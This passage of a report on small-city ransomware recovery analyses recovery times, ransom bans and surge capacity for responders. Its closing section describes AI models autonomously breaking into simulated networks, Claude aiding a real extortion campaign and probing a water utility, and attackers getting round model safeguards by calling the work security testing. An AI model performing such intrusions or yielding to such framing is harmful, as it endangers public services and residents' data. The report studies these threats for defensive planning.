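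The paper doesn't isolate the effect of a plan, though. A town that has never written one has probably also neglected its backups and staff training, so any of these could have caused the longer outage.

Practice with manual work can limit the harm from an outage even when it doesn't speed up the repair. The Port of Seattle, a public body that runs marinas as well as an airport and a seaport, took its systems offline during an attack in August 2024. Staff at one marina already checked the moored boats twice a day, wrote the results in a notebook and entered them in a database later. They kept checking the boats and writing in the notebook until the database returned "several months later", according to Port of Seattle's *Recovery Effort Data Integrity* (2025). The auditors found little effect on the port's ability to monitor and account for revenue. The outage seems to have done very little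 harm, although it would look terrible on a recovery curve.

Contracts signed in advance probably gave Nevada a head start of at most about a day over Saint Paul. That can limit the damage if the attack is still spreading, but it can't by itself explain a difference of about two months.

Simply comparing outages can make outside help look useless or even harmful, because states send teams to the places in most trouble. The City of Saint Paul (2025) credited the National Guard with speeding up its recovery, but that recovery was among the slower ones in the table. A fair test would compare similar attacks on similar cities, only some of which got help.

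A protective shutdown doesn't explain the difference between fast and slow recoveries either, since Fort Scott and Suisun City both had one. The checks a city requires before it reconnects seem to matter more. Suisun City planned to keep its whole system down while it cleared each function, KQED reported, and Saint Paul checked nearly every employee and device. But Foster City also shut down nearly everything and had most services back within 25 days, so strict checking can't fully explain slow recoveries.

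The clearest pattern is that services on separate servers kept running during attacks. Separation leaves less to rebuild, though it doesn't make the rebuild any faster. When ransomware hit Adams County, Mississippi, in April 2026, it blocked access to court records, but the sheriff's office kept working because it used separate servers, according to Topping's article on Vicksburg. Separation protected Fort Scott's police in the same way.

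### What surveys say about time and cost

The largest recent survey found much faster recoveries. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 55% of victims recovered fully within a week, 83% within a month and 97% within three months. Sophos, which sells security products, commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to question 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries, all from organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that ransomware had hit in the past year. Of the six small cities in the table that were attacked in 2026 and have usable dates, only Fort Scott recovered within a week.

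Part of the explanation is that Sophos counts attacks that failed to encrypt any data, which were 44% of the total. If all of those victims recovered within a week, they would account for 44 of the 55 percentage points, and the remaining 11 would be about 20% of the victims whose data was encrypted. Sophos doesn't report recovery times for the two groups separately, so the share of victims with encrypted data who recovered within a week could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%. A figure near the bottom of that range would fit the city cases much better.

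Sophos doesn't split its recovery times by sector either. The most recent cost figure here for state and local government is two years old, an average of $2.83 million, excluding ransoms, in SC Media's *State and local governments see decline in ransomware attacks* (2024). That was up from $1.21 million a year earlier. Across all sectors, the 2026 average was $1.7 million worldwide and, according to Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the U.S. 2026* (2026), $2.51 million in the United States. The worldwide median was $375,000, so a few very expensive recoveries pull up the average. A small city should probably plan for something closer to the median, since Middletown's immediate response cost about $329,000.

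Sophos also found that local and state governments were the most likely of any sector to pay the ransom. In the 2026 survey, 72% of those with encrypted data paid, compared with 48% of all victims. The sector figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points if the 1,214 victims with encrypted data were spread evenly across the 15 sectors, or about 80 per sector.

The trend is also unclear. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in State and Local Government 2023* (2023) put the share that paid at 34%. SC Media gives 54% for the 2024 edition, but StateScoop (2024) reported 20% for the same edition and quoted a Sophos executive saying governments had become less willing to pay. It's fairly safe to conclude that many governments pay, but not that the share has doubled.

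Ransom figures differ even more. Sophos (2025) reported a median payment of $2.5 million by state and local governments, while Comparitech's median demand on government bodies in the first half of 2026 was $100,000. The two figures cover different years and samples, and Sophos excludes organisations with fewer than 100 employees. Neither is a good guide to what a particular city would face.

### Which outages become public

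Most of the dates in the table are known because a city chose to publish them or a reporter asked. Norcross said nothing publicly for a month. A city that had repaired everything in that time might never have mentioned ransomware, so quick recoveries are probably missing from the table. The press also has more time to notice long outages. Both effects make cities look slower to recover than they are.

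Other biases work in the opposite direction, making recoveries look faster. Cities declare their own recoveries, and outsiders can rarely check. Acworth, Georgia, said it had restored all its systems ten days after an incident in June 2026, but it never named the affected services or confirmed that ransomware was involved. Coverage also tends to end before the repairs are complete. Two of the six small cities from 2026 had recovered by the last update, taking under two weeks on average. With the four unfinished recoveries included, the median is more than 22 days, however soon afterwards those cities finished.

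Ransom payments are probably the least visible part of these recoveries. Of the seven victims in the table whose decision is known, five refused to pay, which is hard to reconcile with Sophos' 72% payment rate. Sophos surveys people anonymously, whereas mayors have good reason to announce that they refused to pay criminals and may prefer not to disclose a payment.

### Does paying speed up recovery?

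Supporters of allowing ransom payments point out that the decryption key may be the only way to recover some data, and that an outage can cost far more than the ransom. In Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (2022), Ron Pierce, who runs an IT consultancy in North Carolina, called payment "a last resort" that towns may need in a crisis. This argument is hard to dismiss when a town has no usable backups and its 911 centre is failing.

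Opponents answer that the decryption key can be slow or faulty, that the victim has to rebuild anyway and that each payment encourages more attacks. Paying also doesn't guarantee that the gang will delete the data it stole. Few victims seem to lose all their encrypted data. In Sophos' 2026 survey, only 2% of victims with encrypted data recovered none of it by any method.

The need to rebuild limits how much time even a perfect key can save. Let a be the days needed to rebuild the identity system, b the days needed to recover the data without a key, and k the days needed with one. If the two jobs run side by side, the key saves

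max(a, b) − max(a, k) days.

In the earlier permit example, rebuilding the login directory took 10 days and recovering the data without backups took 14. A decryption key that cut the data work to 3 days would restore the service only 4 days sooner, because the directory would still take 10. With good backups, the key would save no time. If the key has only a 50% chance of working, the expected saving without backups falls to 2 days, and the city has to decide whether that is worth paying the ransom and encouraging other gangs.

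When no other copy of the data exists, b has no limit, and the city has to decide what the records are worth rather than how fast it can recover. Paying the ransom is easiest to defend in this situation, which a city can largely avoid by protecting its backups.

The cases don't show that payers recover faster. Colonial paid and restarted in 5.5 days, but it also had good backups, and its decryption tool only partly worked. Riviera Beach also agreed to pay and still couldn't read its data three weeks after the attack. Circleville and Nevada recovered in under a month without paying, while Saint Paul took much longer. Sophos doesn't compare the recovery times of payers and non-payers, and it would be hard to tell from such a comparison whether paying helped. SC Media reports that 44% of state and local victims in the 2024 edition both paid and used backups. Payers may also have suffered worse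 attacks.

For a city with working backups, then, there is little reason to expect payment to bring services back much sooner.

### Laws against paying

North Carolina was the first American state to ban its public bodies from paying ransoms. Its law forbids state agencies and local governments, including school districts and community colleges, to pay or even communicate with the attackers, and requires them to consult the state's IT department instead (North Carolina General Assembly, *State entities and ransomware payments*, 2021). Florida followed in 2022 with a law under which a state agency, county or municipality "may not pay or otherwise comply with a ransom demand" (Florida Senate, *Ransomware incident compliance*, 2023). Riviera Beach, Florida, which paid a ransom in 2019, could not legally do so again. Tennessee also restricts payments by public bodies (Consumer Financial Services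 Law Monitor, 2024).

The United Kingdom plans to go further but has not yet changed the law. In January 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a ban on ransom payments by the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure, a system for preventing payments by other victims, and compulsory reporting. The government confirmed the ban on 3 December 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The ban would cover councils, schools and hospitals, and the government intends to enact it through the National Security Bill.

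The government has scaled back the other two proposals. Under the new plan, medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026). Victims outside the ban would disclose a payment only after making it, so officials could not stop it.

A ban on ransom payments is meant to discourage attacks by removing the reward, but critics doubt that gangs choose their victims so carefully. John Stark, a cybersecurity consultant who teaches at Duke University's law school, told Government Technology that attackers aren't always rational or aware of state laws. Under the British plan, gangs may not know which infrastructure companies are barred from paying, because the government won't publish a full list. This matters less for councils, which are easy to recognise.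 An analyst warned in StateScoop that gangs might also put more pressure on victims who can still pay.

Early figures from North Carolina are inconclusive. Ransomware hit ten public bodies there in the first half of 2022. Publicly known attacks that year were running above the 2021 level but below the 17 recorded in 2020. Numbers this small could vary that much by chance, and nationwide trends also affect them.

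There is even less evidence about recovery times. A North Carolina official named Main said the state's ban on ransomware payments takes the payment decision "off the table" and lets the state's response team streamline its work, according to The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*. This could save some time, since managers would not have to spend the first days debating and negotiating. Even so, the state's chief information officer said some recoveries could take weeks.

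Bans on ransom payments mainly hurt cities that have lost their backups. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *Ransomware*, wrote that a public body is in a very difficult position when paying is the only viable way to restore its data. Erick Galinkin, a researcher at the security firm Rapid7, warned that a ban without investment in backups could lead to irreversible losses. North Carolina's ban came with no new money for cybersecurity. The British government is offering £90 million alongside its own ban, but the money is for small and medium-sized businesses, so councils would need other funds to protect their backups.

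No one seems to have compared recoveries in states with and without a ban on ransom payments. Researchers would need to know who was attacked and when each service returned, but in 2022 North Carolina declined to release a full list of victims, citing security.

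## When many governments are hit at once

Many of the cities described so far relied on outside help to recover, and apparently none had to wait because its helpers were busy elsewhere. Saint Paul had the National Guard for 17 days, and Suisun City's dispatchers moved into a neighbouring county's centre. Even so, Minnesota's governor said the attack on Saint Paul "exceeded both internal and commercial response capabilities", according to The Record's *Minnesota governor activates National Guard after cyberattack on state capital* (2025). If dozens of cities needed that much help in the same week, most would probably recover more slowly than cities attacked alone.

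### Who can come to help

Surge capacity means outside responders who can go to a victim. Nobody seems to have published a national count of them, but a few figures indicate the scale.

| Source of help | What it does | What is known of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Response firms | Investigate, remove the intruder, help rebuild | No public count of teams |
| Software and equipment suppliers | Repair and reinstall their own products | One German recovery needed more than 50 outside partners of all kinds |
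| State teams | Coordinate, visit victims, analyse the malware | Varies by state |
| National Guard | Sends technicians to the site | 34 people in Saint Paul, about half a dozen in Colorado |
| Federal agencies | Investigate the crime, analyse malware, advise | CISA has roughly 2,000 staff, in all roles |
| Information-sharing centres | Warn members and help them respond | The main US centre had 5,618 members in June 2026 |

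Adding up these sources of help would overstate how much is available. Guard members have civilian jobs, and some may already work for a response firm or a city under attack. A response firm can sign contracts with more clients than it could serve in one week. Neighbouring governments can help only if their own systems still work, and nearly all of Vermont's police agencies lost the same dispatch software at once.

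### Federal support in 2025 and 2026

The United States has reduced federal help for local governments since early 2025. Their main information-sharing centre, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), belongs to the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. The federal government announced a $10 million cut to the centre's funding in March 2025, and its emergency money ran out at the end of September, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025).

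The centre then had to charge for membership, which had been free. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that the centre had 18,574 members when the funding ended and 5,618 by mid-June 2026, a drop of about 70%. It's hard to say how much protection was lost. Some of those who left may have used the free service very little, and Kentucky decided the fee was poor value. The nonprofit's chief executive, John Gilligan, says the centre's threat information is as good as before. But Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there also lost access.

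CISA (2025) described the end of the agreement as planned and pointed governments to its own free scans, regional advisers and federal grants. The legal authority for the main grant programme lapsed on the day the agreement ended. Congress revived it in November 2025, but only until 30 January 2026 and without new money, according to StateTech's *Congress revives state and local cyber grants* (2025). Quinlan (2026) reported in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* that Congress still hadn't renewed it by September 2026. State and local associations had asked the Senate for $300 million for one year, with 80% going to local services. Grants like these don't supply responders in an emergency, but a town that spends one on offline backups may need less help later.

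FEMA, the federal disaster agency, at first barred governments from spending these grants on MS-ISAC membership because it couldn't tell whether the bundled costs were reasonable (Center for Internet Security, *Cybersecurity Grant Funding*). The Center for Internet Security has since announced that grants can pay for membership, which helps governments that still have grant money.

CISA has lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reports that the agency plans to hire 300 people, while the proposed 2027 budget would eliminate nearly 900 more positions. Even before these cuts, in early 2020, Texas officials faced waits of at least 18 months for some of CISA's voluntary services, a category that included security assessments.

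Some of this may change, because Bennie Thompson, who expects to chair the House Homeland Security Committee again, wants to extend the grants and speed up CISA's hiring (Starks, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, 2026). Technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee also pressed for the grants in November, partly because they expect faster, AI-powered attacks (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026).

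### Twenty-three Texas governments in one morning

Texas had to help many governments at once in August 2019. *Texas Governance and Authorities for Cyberattack Response* (Boylan, Tepe and Davis, 2019) says the attackers targeted managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' computers. The mayor of Keene, one of the affected cities, said many of the other victims used the same provider as his city, according to ITPro's *Hacked Texas government agencies face $2.5 million ransom*.

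Most of this timeline comes from Amanda Crawford, who led the state's technology agency and told the US Senate about the response (Crawford, 2020, *What States, Locals, and the Business Community Should Know and Do*).

| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 August, 8:36 a.m. | The state learns of attacks on eight local governments |
| 16 August, about 10:30 a.m. | The count is nearing 19, and one community's water control system is down |
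| 16 August, just after 11 a.m. | The governor declares a disaster |
| 17 August, noon | Responders have identified all 23 victims and ranked them by urgency |
| 18 to 20 August | Responders finish visiting every victim |
| 23 August | No victim needs state support any longer |
| 9 September | More than half of the victims are back to normal operations |

This report gives a range of dates for the visits because Crawford testified that they were complete by the end of 18 August, while a timeline in the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas-Sized Attack Gets Texas-Sized Response* (2020) gives 20 August. The same document says every victim was "back to business in just one week". That is true of the most important services, but Smart Cities Dive (2019) reported that only "more than half" of the victims were fully back to normal 24 days after the attack.

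The response was still impressively fast. One team travelled more than ten hours to reach its site. The state spent about a tenth of the $2.5 million ransom demand on its response, or roughly $11,000 per victim, though this excludes what the towns spent on rebuilding.

Crawford credits preparation. A 2017 law had required a statewide response plan, and the agencies had practised it. Texas had also negotiated a contract that let local governments call in a security firm at agreed prices and with guaranteed response times, without paying a retainer. Such a guarantee is useful in an ordinary month, but it doesn't give the firm more technicians if hundreds of clients call on the same day.

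The victims were also mostly small, and Texas could concentrate on them. The state knew of 57 ransomware incidents at its public bodies in 2019, or fewer than one a week excluding the August attack. If several other states had needed help that Friday, Texas would have had to share the federal agencies and private firms that joined its response.

### One German provider, 72 municipalities

The Texas victims shared a provider but had separate computers, so responders had to visit each one. In western Germany, 72 municipalities and districts ran much of their work on the central systems of Südwestfalen-IT, a provider they own together. Ransomware encrypted those systems on the night of 29 October 2023. About 160 applications stopped working, and the attack affected 1.6 million residents, according to Südwestfalen-IT's *Ein Jahr nach dem Hackerangriff* (2024).

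The provider shut everything down as soon as it detected the attack. That November, Südwestfalen-IT (2023) announced that an outside investigation had found that this kept the malware out of the municipalities' own systems. The shutdown also cut off offices whose computers were clean. On 1 November the provider appointed a coordinator to help those offices find workarounds, and on 10 November two districts regained limited phone service (Südwestfalen-IT, *Südwestfalen IT arbeitet am Wiederaufbau der Basis-Infrastruktur*, 2023).

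The main applications took much longer. In January the provider aimed to restore the first essential ones to normal operation by the end of March, five months after the attack. It left crisis mode after 11 months, when 98% of the services its members had prioritised were running again (Südwestfalen-IT (2024)).

The delay came even though all of the more than 700 backups survived. Technicians had to check and restore each backup separately, reinstall 871 servers and clean another 592. Many applications had custom features for particular towns, and the provider held 210 rounds of talks with its members during the recovery. Its managing director, Mirco Pinske, now wants all members to use the same program for the same task.

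Repairing the systems centrally almost certainly took less work than 72 separate rebuilds would have. The provider's employees spent about 43,000 hours on the crisis, only slightly more than the 39,590 Dallas spent on its own. The German total leaves out work by the municipalities' staff and outside partners, so the size of the saving is uncertain. But small towns had to wait for a recovery on the scale of a large city's, whereas Fort Scott had rebuilt its own systems in five days.

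*Lessons Learned for Local Cybersecurity* (Schmidt, Mahula and Crompvoets, 2025) calls this danger a "cluster risk". The two local officials interviewed for the paper nevertheless wanted to keep the shared provider, because small municipalities can't afford enough security staff. They preferred to divide the network into more sections and exclude members that don't meet minimum standards. Both sat in the provider's assembly, so they may have been more sympathetic to it than other local politicians. Some cities restored certain functions on their own, which suggests that a member can use a shared provider and still keep a way to work without it.

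### Six days to repair, weeks to reconnect

A narrower shared system can recover much faster. Miljödata, a Swedish company, supplies software for medical certificates, work injuries and employees' rehabilitation. According to *200 Swedish municipalities impacted by a major cyberattack on IT provider* (Paganini, 2025), an attack on 23 August 2025 disrupted more than 200 municipalities. Residents probably noticed little, because these systems mainly serve managers and personnel departments.

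Miljödata isolated its systems and planned to reopen them on 29 August, six days after the attack. Customers decided for themselves when to resume using them. The Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences (SLU) restarted its rehabilitation software on 1 September (SLU, *Cyber Incident at Miljödata Leads to Personal Data Leak*, 2025). Karlstad University asked the company to keep it disconnected until the investigation was complete (Karlstad University, *Update about cyberattack on system provider*, 2025). Umeå University was still analysing the risks on 30 September, 38 days after the attack (Umeå University, *After the cyberattack*, 2025).

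The cautious customers had good reason to wait. Miljödata at first saw no sign that the attackers had taken data, but on 5 September it confirmed to the municipality of Lerum that they had. Köpings kommun's *Samlad information om Miljödatas cyberläcka* puts the number of people whose data appeared online at about 1.3 million, roughly one Swede in eight. A central repair could restore the software for every customer, but it couldn't undo the leak or settle their doubts.

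### Unconnected attacks in August 2026

At least eight American local governments reported attacks from the first 18 days of August 2026, and they had no known supplier in common. IANS lists four of the incidents and describes them as apparently unrelated. They are the Suisun City attack, ransomware in Coweta, Oklahoma, on 5 August, a network shutdown in Mitchell, South Dakota, on 7 August, and the loss of phone and fax lines in Washburn County, Wisconsin, which the county disclosed on 10 August. Norcross, Lancaster, Circleville and Fort Scott also reported attacks.

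Such a cluster can occur without a common cause. At the rate Comparitech recorded for American government bodies in the first half of 2026, about six attacks would be expected in any 18-day period.

Each government needed its own recovery, because repairing Coweta's systems did not restore Mitchell's. But the eight victims were spread across seven states, with two in Ohio, so each could turn to its own state's responders and to neighbours with working systems. All eight could have asked the FBI and the larger response firms for help, but there are no reports that any government had to wait.

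### A queue for help

A simple calculation shows how waits could grow if many more governments needed separate help. Suppose N victims need a team at the same time, and c teams each spend s days with one victim before moving to the next. The last group waits

(⌈N/c⌉ − 1)s days,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 40 cities, 10 teams and the 17 days that the Guard spent in Saint Paul, the teams need four rounds, and the last 10 cities wait 51 days before help arrives. The average wait is about 26 days.

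These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody knows how many teams would be available, and Saint Paul is larger than most victims. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Assumption | Wait for the last group |
|---|---|
| 40 cities, 10 teams, 17 days each | 51 days |
| 20 teams instead of 10 | 17 days |
| 2 days per city instead of 17 | 6 days |
| Half the cities can rebuild alone | 17 days |

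If all 40 cities used one provider, the teams could work on its systems together and no city would have to wait its turn. In the original example, a team finishes with the average city on day 42.5, so a central repair would be better for that city if it took less than 42.5 days. Miljödata's repair took far less time than that, but Südwestfalen-IT's took longer.

The formula leaves out triage, in which responders help the most urgent cases first. Texas ranked all its victims by noon on the second day. A failing dispatch centre would therefore probably not wait 51 days, though a permit office might wait longer. The formula also leaves out remote help, which lets one specialist advise several cities on the same day, and in the basic example no city can rebuild alone. These simplifications make the 51-day figure too pessimistic. But the formula also depends on teams working for 68 days without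 a break, and Guard members would probably have to return to their civilian jobs before then.

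## What AI already changes in attacks

Governments have to queue for help only if attackers hit many of them at about the same time. Breaking into a network takes hours of skilled work, which has probably limited how many cities a gang can attack. AI may be raising that limit. An AI-enabled attack is an intrusion in which an AI model does the work of human attackers or substantially speeds it up.

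Attackers use AI in very different ways. A criminal who has a chatbot polish a deceptive email or write a short script still has to do most of the break-in. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an analysis for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu calls an attack AI-operated only when a model carries out the intrusion itself, choosing commands, reading the results and adjusting. AI-operated attacks matter most for cities because they could replace the work of skilled attackers instead of just saving them some time.

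### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures this ability by having models try to break into simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

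OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help.

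| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | 3 of 10 attempts |
| After April | Later version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| After April | Later version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened) | Never |
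| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 runs |

The results for the later version of Mythos come from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and the count of 12 runs comes from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts are more informative. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so Astra's true rate under the test's conditions is probably higher than that. By comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, as The Decoder reported, but never solved Zero Energy.

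### How close the tests come to a real attack

AISI ran the December test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. Each condition made the break-in easier, but some matter more than others for a city.

The lack of defenders in these tests may be fairly realistic for a small town, where nobody is watching the network at 3 a.m., but it would be much less realistic for a large city with a round-the-clock security team. The tests also don't penalize a model for setting off alarms, so it can try things that would get a careful intruder caught.

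The effect of the setup error is harder to judge. An employee's stolen password also gives an attacker some starting access, but one clerk's account may give far less access than the models had.

Cyber safeguards limit what people can do with the public versions. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to get around these safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still gets through, but an intrusion takes many requests, and OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

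The test was probably harder in one respect than attacking a typical city, because its designers had modelled the likely threats to Zero Energy and reviewed its security, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Few towns have done as much for their own networks, and Fort Scott's office network had no internal divisions.

Some accidental evidence also comes from outside the simulations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

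### What a break-in costs

In April, one could reasonably argue that a human expert was still better value than an AI model. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that each complete run through The Last Ones cost about $2,900 to $3,500 with Mythos Preview, including the cost of failed attempts. He estimated that a human would cost $1,750 to $2,625, assuming 14 hours of work at British rates. Using AISI's estimate of 20 hours, the human would have cost $2,500 to $3,800, probably about the same as the model.

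By December, AISI put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, roughly the price of one hour of Bowley's human expert. Thesis9 reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. These runs were on a harder network than the one Bowley considered, so the cost of the same job may have fallen even more than these figures suggest. The figures cover only the cost of running the model, and a criminal would also have to find a victim, collect the money and avoid arrest.

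### Documented intrusions

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) gives one of the first detailed accounts of an AI-operated crime. It describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data and demand money from what may have been at least 17 victims in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude searched for weak systems, helped the criminal move through the victims' networks, sorted the stolen files and used the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

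The criminal threatened to publish the data but didn't encrypt anything, so the victims may not have lost any services. The criminal apparently chose not to encrypt. Anthropic's reconstruction of a summary Claude wrote for the criminal lists encrypting the whole network and destroying the backups among the things the access would allow.

Anthropic could see Claude's part in the crime directly, which outside investigators rarely can. But it has a commercial interest in looking vigilant and in its product looking capable. Nobody else can easily check its account because it doesn't name the victims.

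In 2026 attackers began to share ready-made software for this kind of work. ARTEX, which a developer released that July for authorised security testing, connects to almost any language model and directs it through an intrusion. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates its criminal use to August or earlier. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The victims included South Korean financial institutions, from which attackers took the details of about 67,000 people, and customers of a cloud backup service. The last case is a worrying precedent for any city that stores its backups with such a company.

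ARTEX was reportedly also behind an attack on the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In November, *Switzerland Confirms First AI-Agent Cyberattacks on Local Organisations* (Paganini, 2026) reported the first AI-agent attacks on Swiss organisations.

The evidence about ransomware itself is thinner. Baciu describes an attack on a group of schools in the United Kingdom by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware gang, and judges, mainly from the timing, that a person and a model shared the work. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would probably need longer to rewrite it. New tasks started only after several minutes, as if someone were reading the results and deciding what to do next.

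This is a reasonable inference, but Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's own computer. Baciu acknowledges that he can't tell which model was involved, or whether a person was simply copying text between a chatbot and the victim's machine. Bitdefender also sells protection against such attacks. The claim that AI helped run a ransomware attack is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Has AI attacked a city?

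The clearest documented case is an attack on the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico. It was part of a campaign against nine Mexican government agencies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files in February 2026 and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the ones about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, mostly scripts written by AI.

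The attacker got into the utility's office systems in January 2026 and had Claude explore them. Within hours, Claude had found a server that passed data between the office systems and the control systems, and had rated it a valuable target. The attacker had not asked it to look for industrial equipment and showed no real knowledge of such equipment. Claude then tried and failed to guess the server's password. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

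The attempt shows how AI could change the risk to plants. Ransomware gangs probably have few members who understand industrial equipment, but a model can give some of that understanding to an intruder who came only for data. Dragos stresses, however, that the AI did not provide any new techniques for attacking control systems, and an ordinary password was enough to stop this attempt.

No public account seems to document an AI-operated attack that shut down a city's services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also treats the danger as mostly still to come, warning in its announcement *Cyber chief* (2026) of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

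Some press coverage goes further. *As AI spreads, Midwest's summer cyberattacks may be just the beginning* (Shea, 2026) describes attackers using AI to "turbocharge" campaigns against towns that are short of money, and *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) makes a similar argument about utilities. This may be true in general, but no public evidence seems to show that a model ran the summer's attacks on American water systems. The eight local governments that reported attacks in August 2026 did so within weeks of ARTEX's release, but nobody appears to have linked those attacks to ARTEX.

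Unreported cases are quite likely. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, warns of largely automated campaigns against government and law enforcement since at least October. (The FBI uses "super intelligence" here for AI models in general, including cheap ones.) According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), CISA has responded to such incidents at state and local bodies, but the FBI's notice names no victims and gives no count. A city may not know that an attack on it was AI-operated, because the intruder's commands can look much the same whether a person or an AI wrote them.

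### Who can get the capability

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible, as Anthropic did when it banned the accounts behind the 2025 extortion. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on a private computer, where nobody else can watch for misuse or cut off access. Users can often remove the model's safeguards too.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading models from mid-2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tests of single skills, which AISI considers stronger evidence than its smaller set of simulated networks. On one of those networks,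 The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model for 11 steps and then stalled.

If the same gap applied to the December results, a model that anyone could download would solve Zero Energy between about April and July 2027. AISI warns against this kind of projection because closed models improved unusually fast in 2026 and open models may not keep up.

Software that directs a model can also make up for the model's weaknesses. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). Adding a cheap piece of software then closed the gap. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so its ranking deserves some caution, but criminals have widely used ARTEX, which is software of this kind. AISI didn't tune the open models for its tests, so a determined attacker might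 get somewhat better results from them.

Attackers seem to care more about price than about having the best model. The FBI found that most of the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX it describes used Chinese models, mainly from the low-cost DeepSeek Flash family, which showed no visible resistance when a user described the work as security testing. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

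It is probably too late to withdraw ARTEX. Its developer took it down on 8 October, but copies and a paid version remain available, Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

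### How much AI adds for criminals

Sceptics can point out that attackers don't need AI to break into a city's systems, because stolen passwords and outdated software are often enough. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes how the agency's testers gained control at the level of the identity system in both organisations they tested. The NCSC's account of recent AI-driven attacks also supports the sceptics. Martin reported in November that the NCSC had not seen attackers exploit any new weaknesses, and that it said the AI tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The NCSC also found the tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, and thought that basic precautions would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

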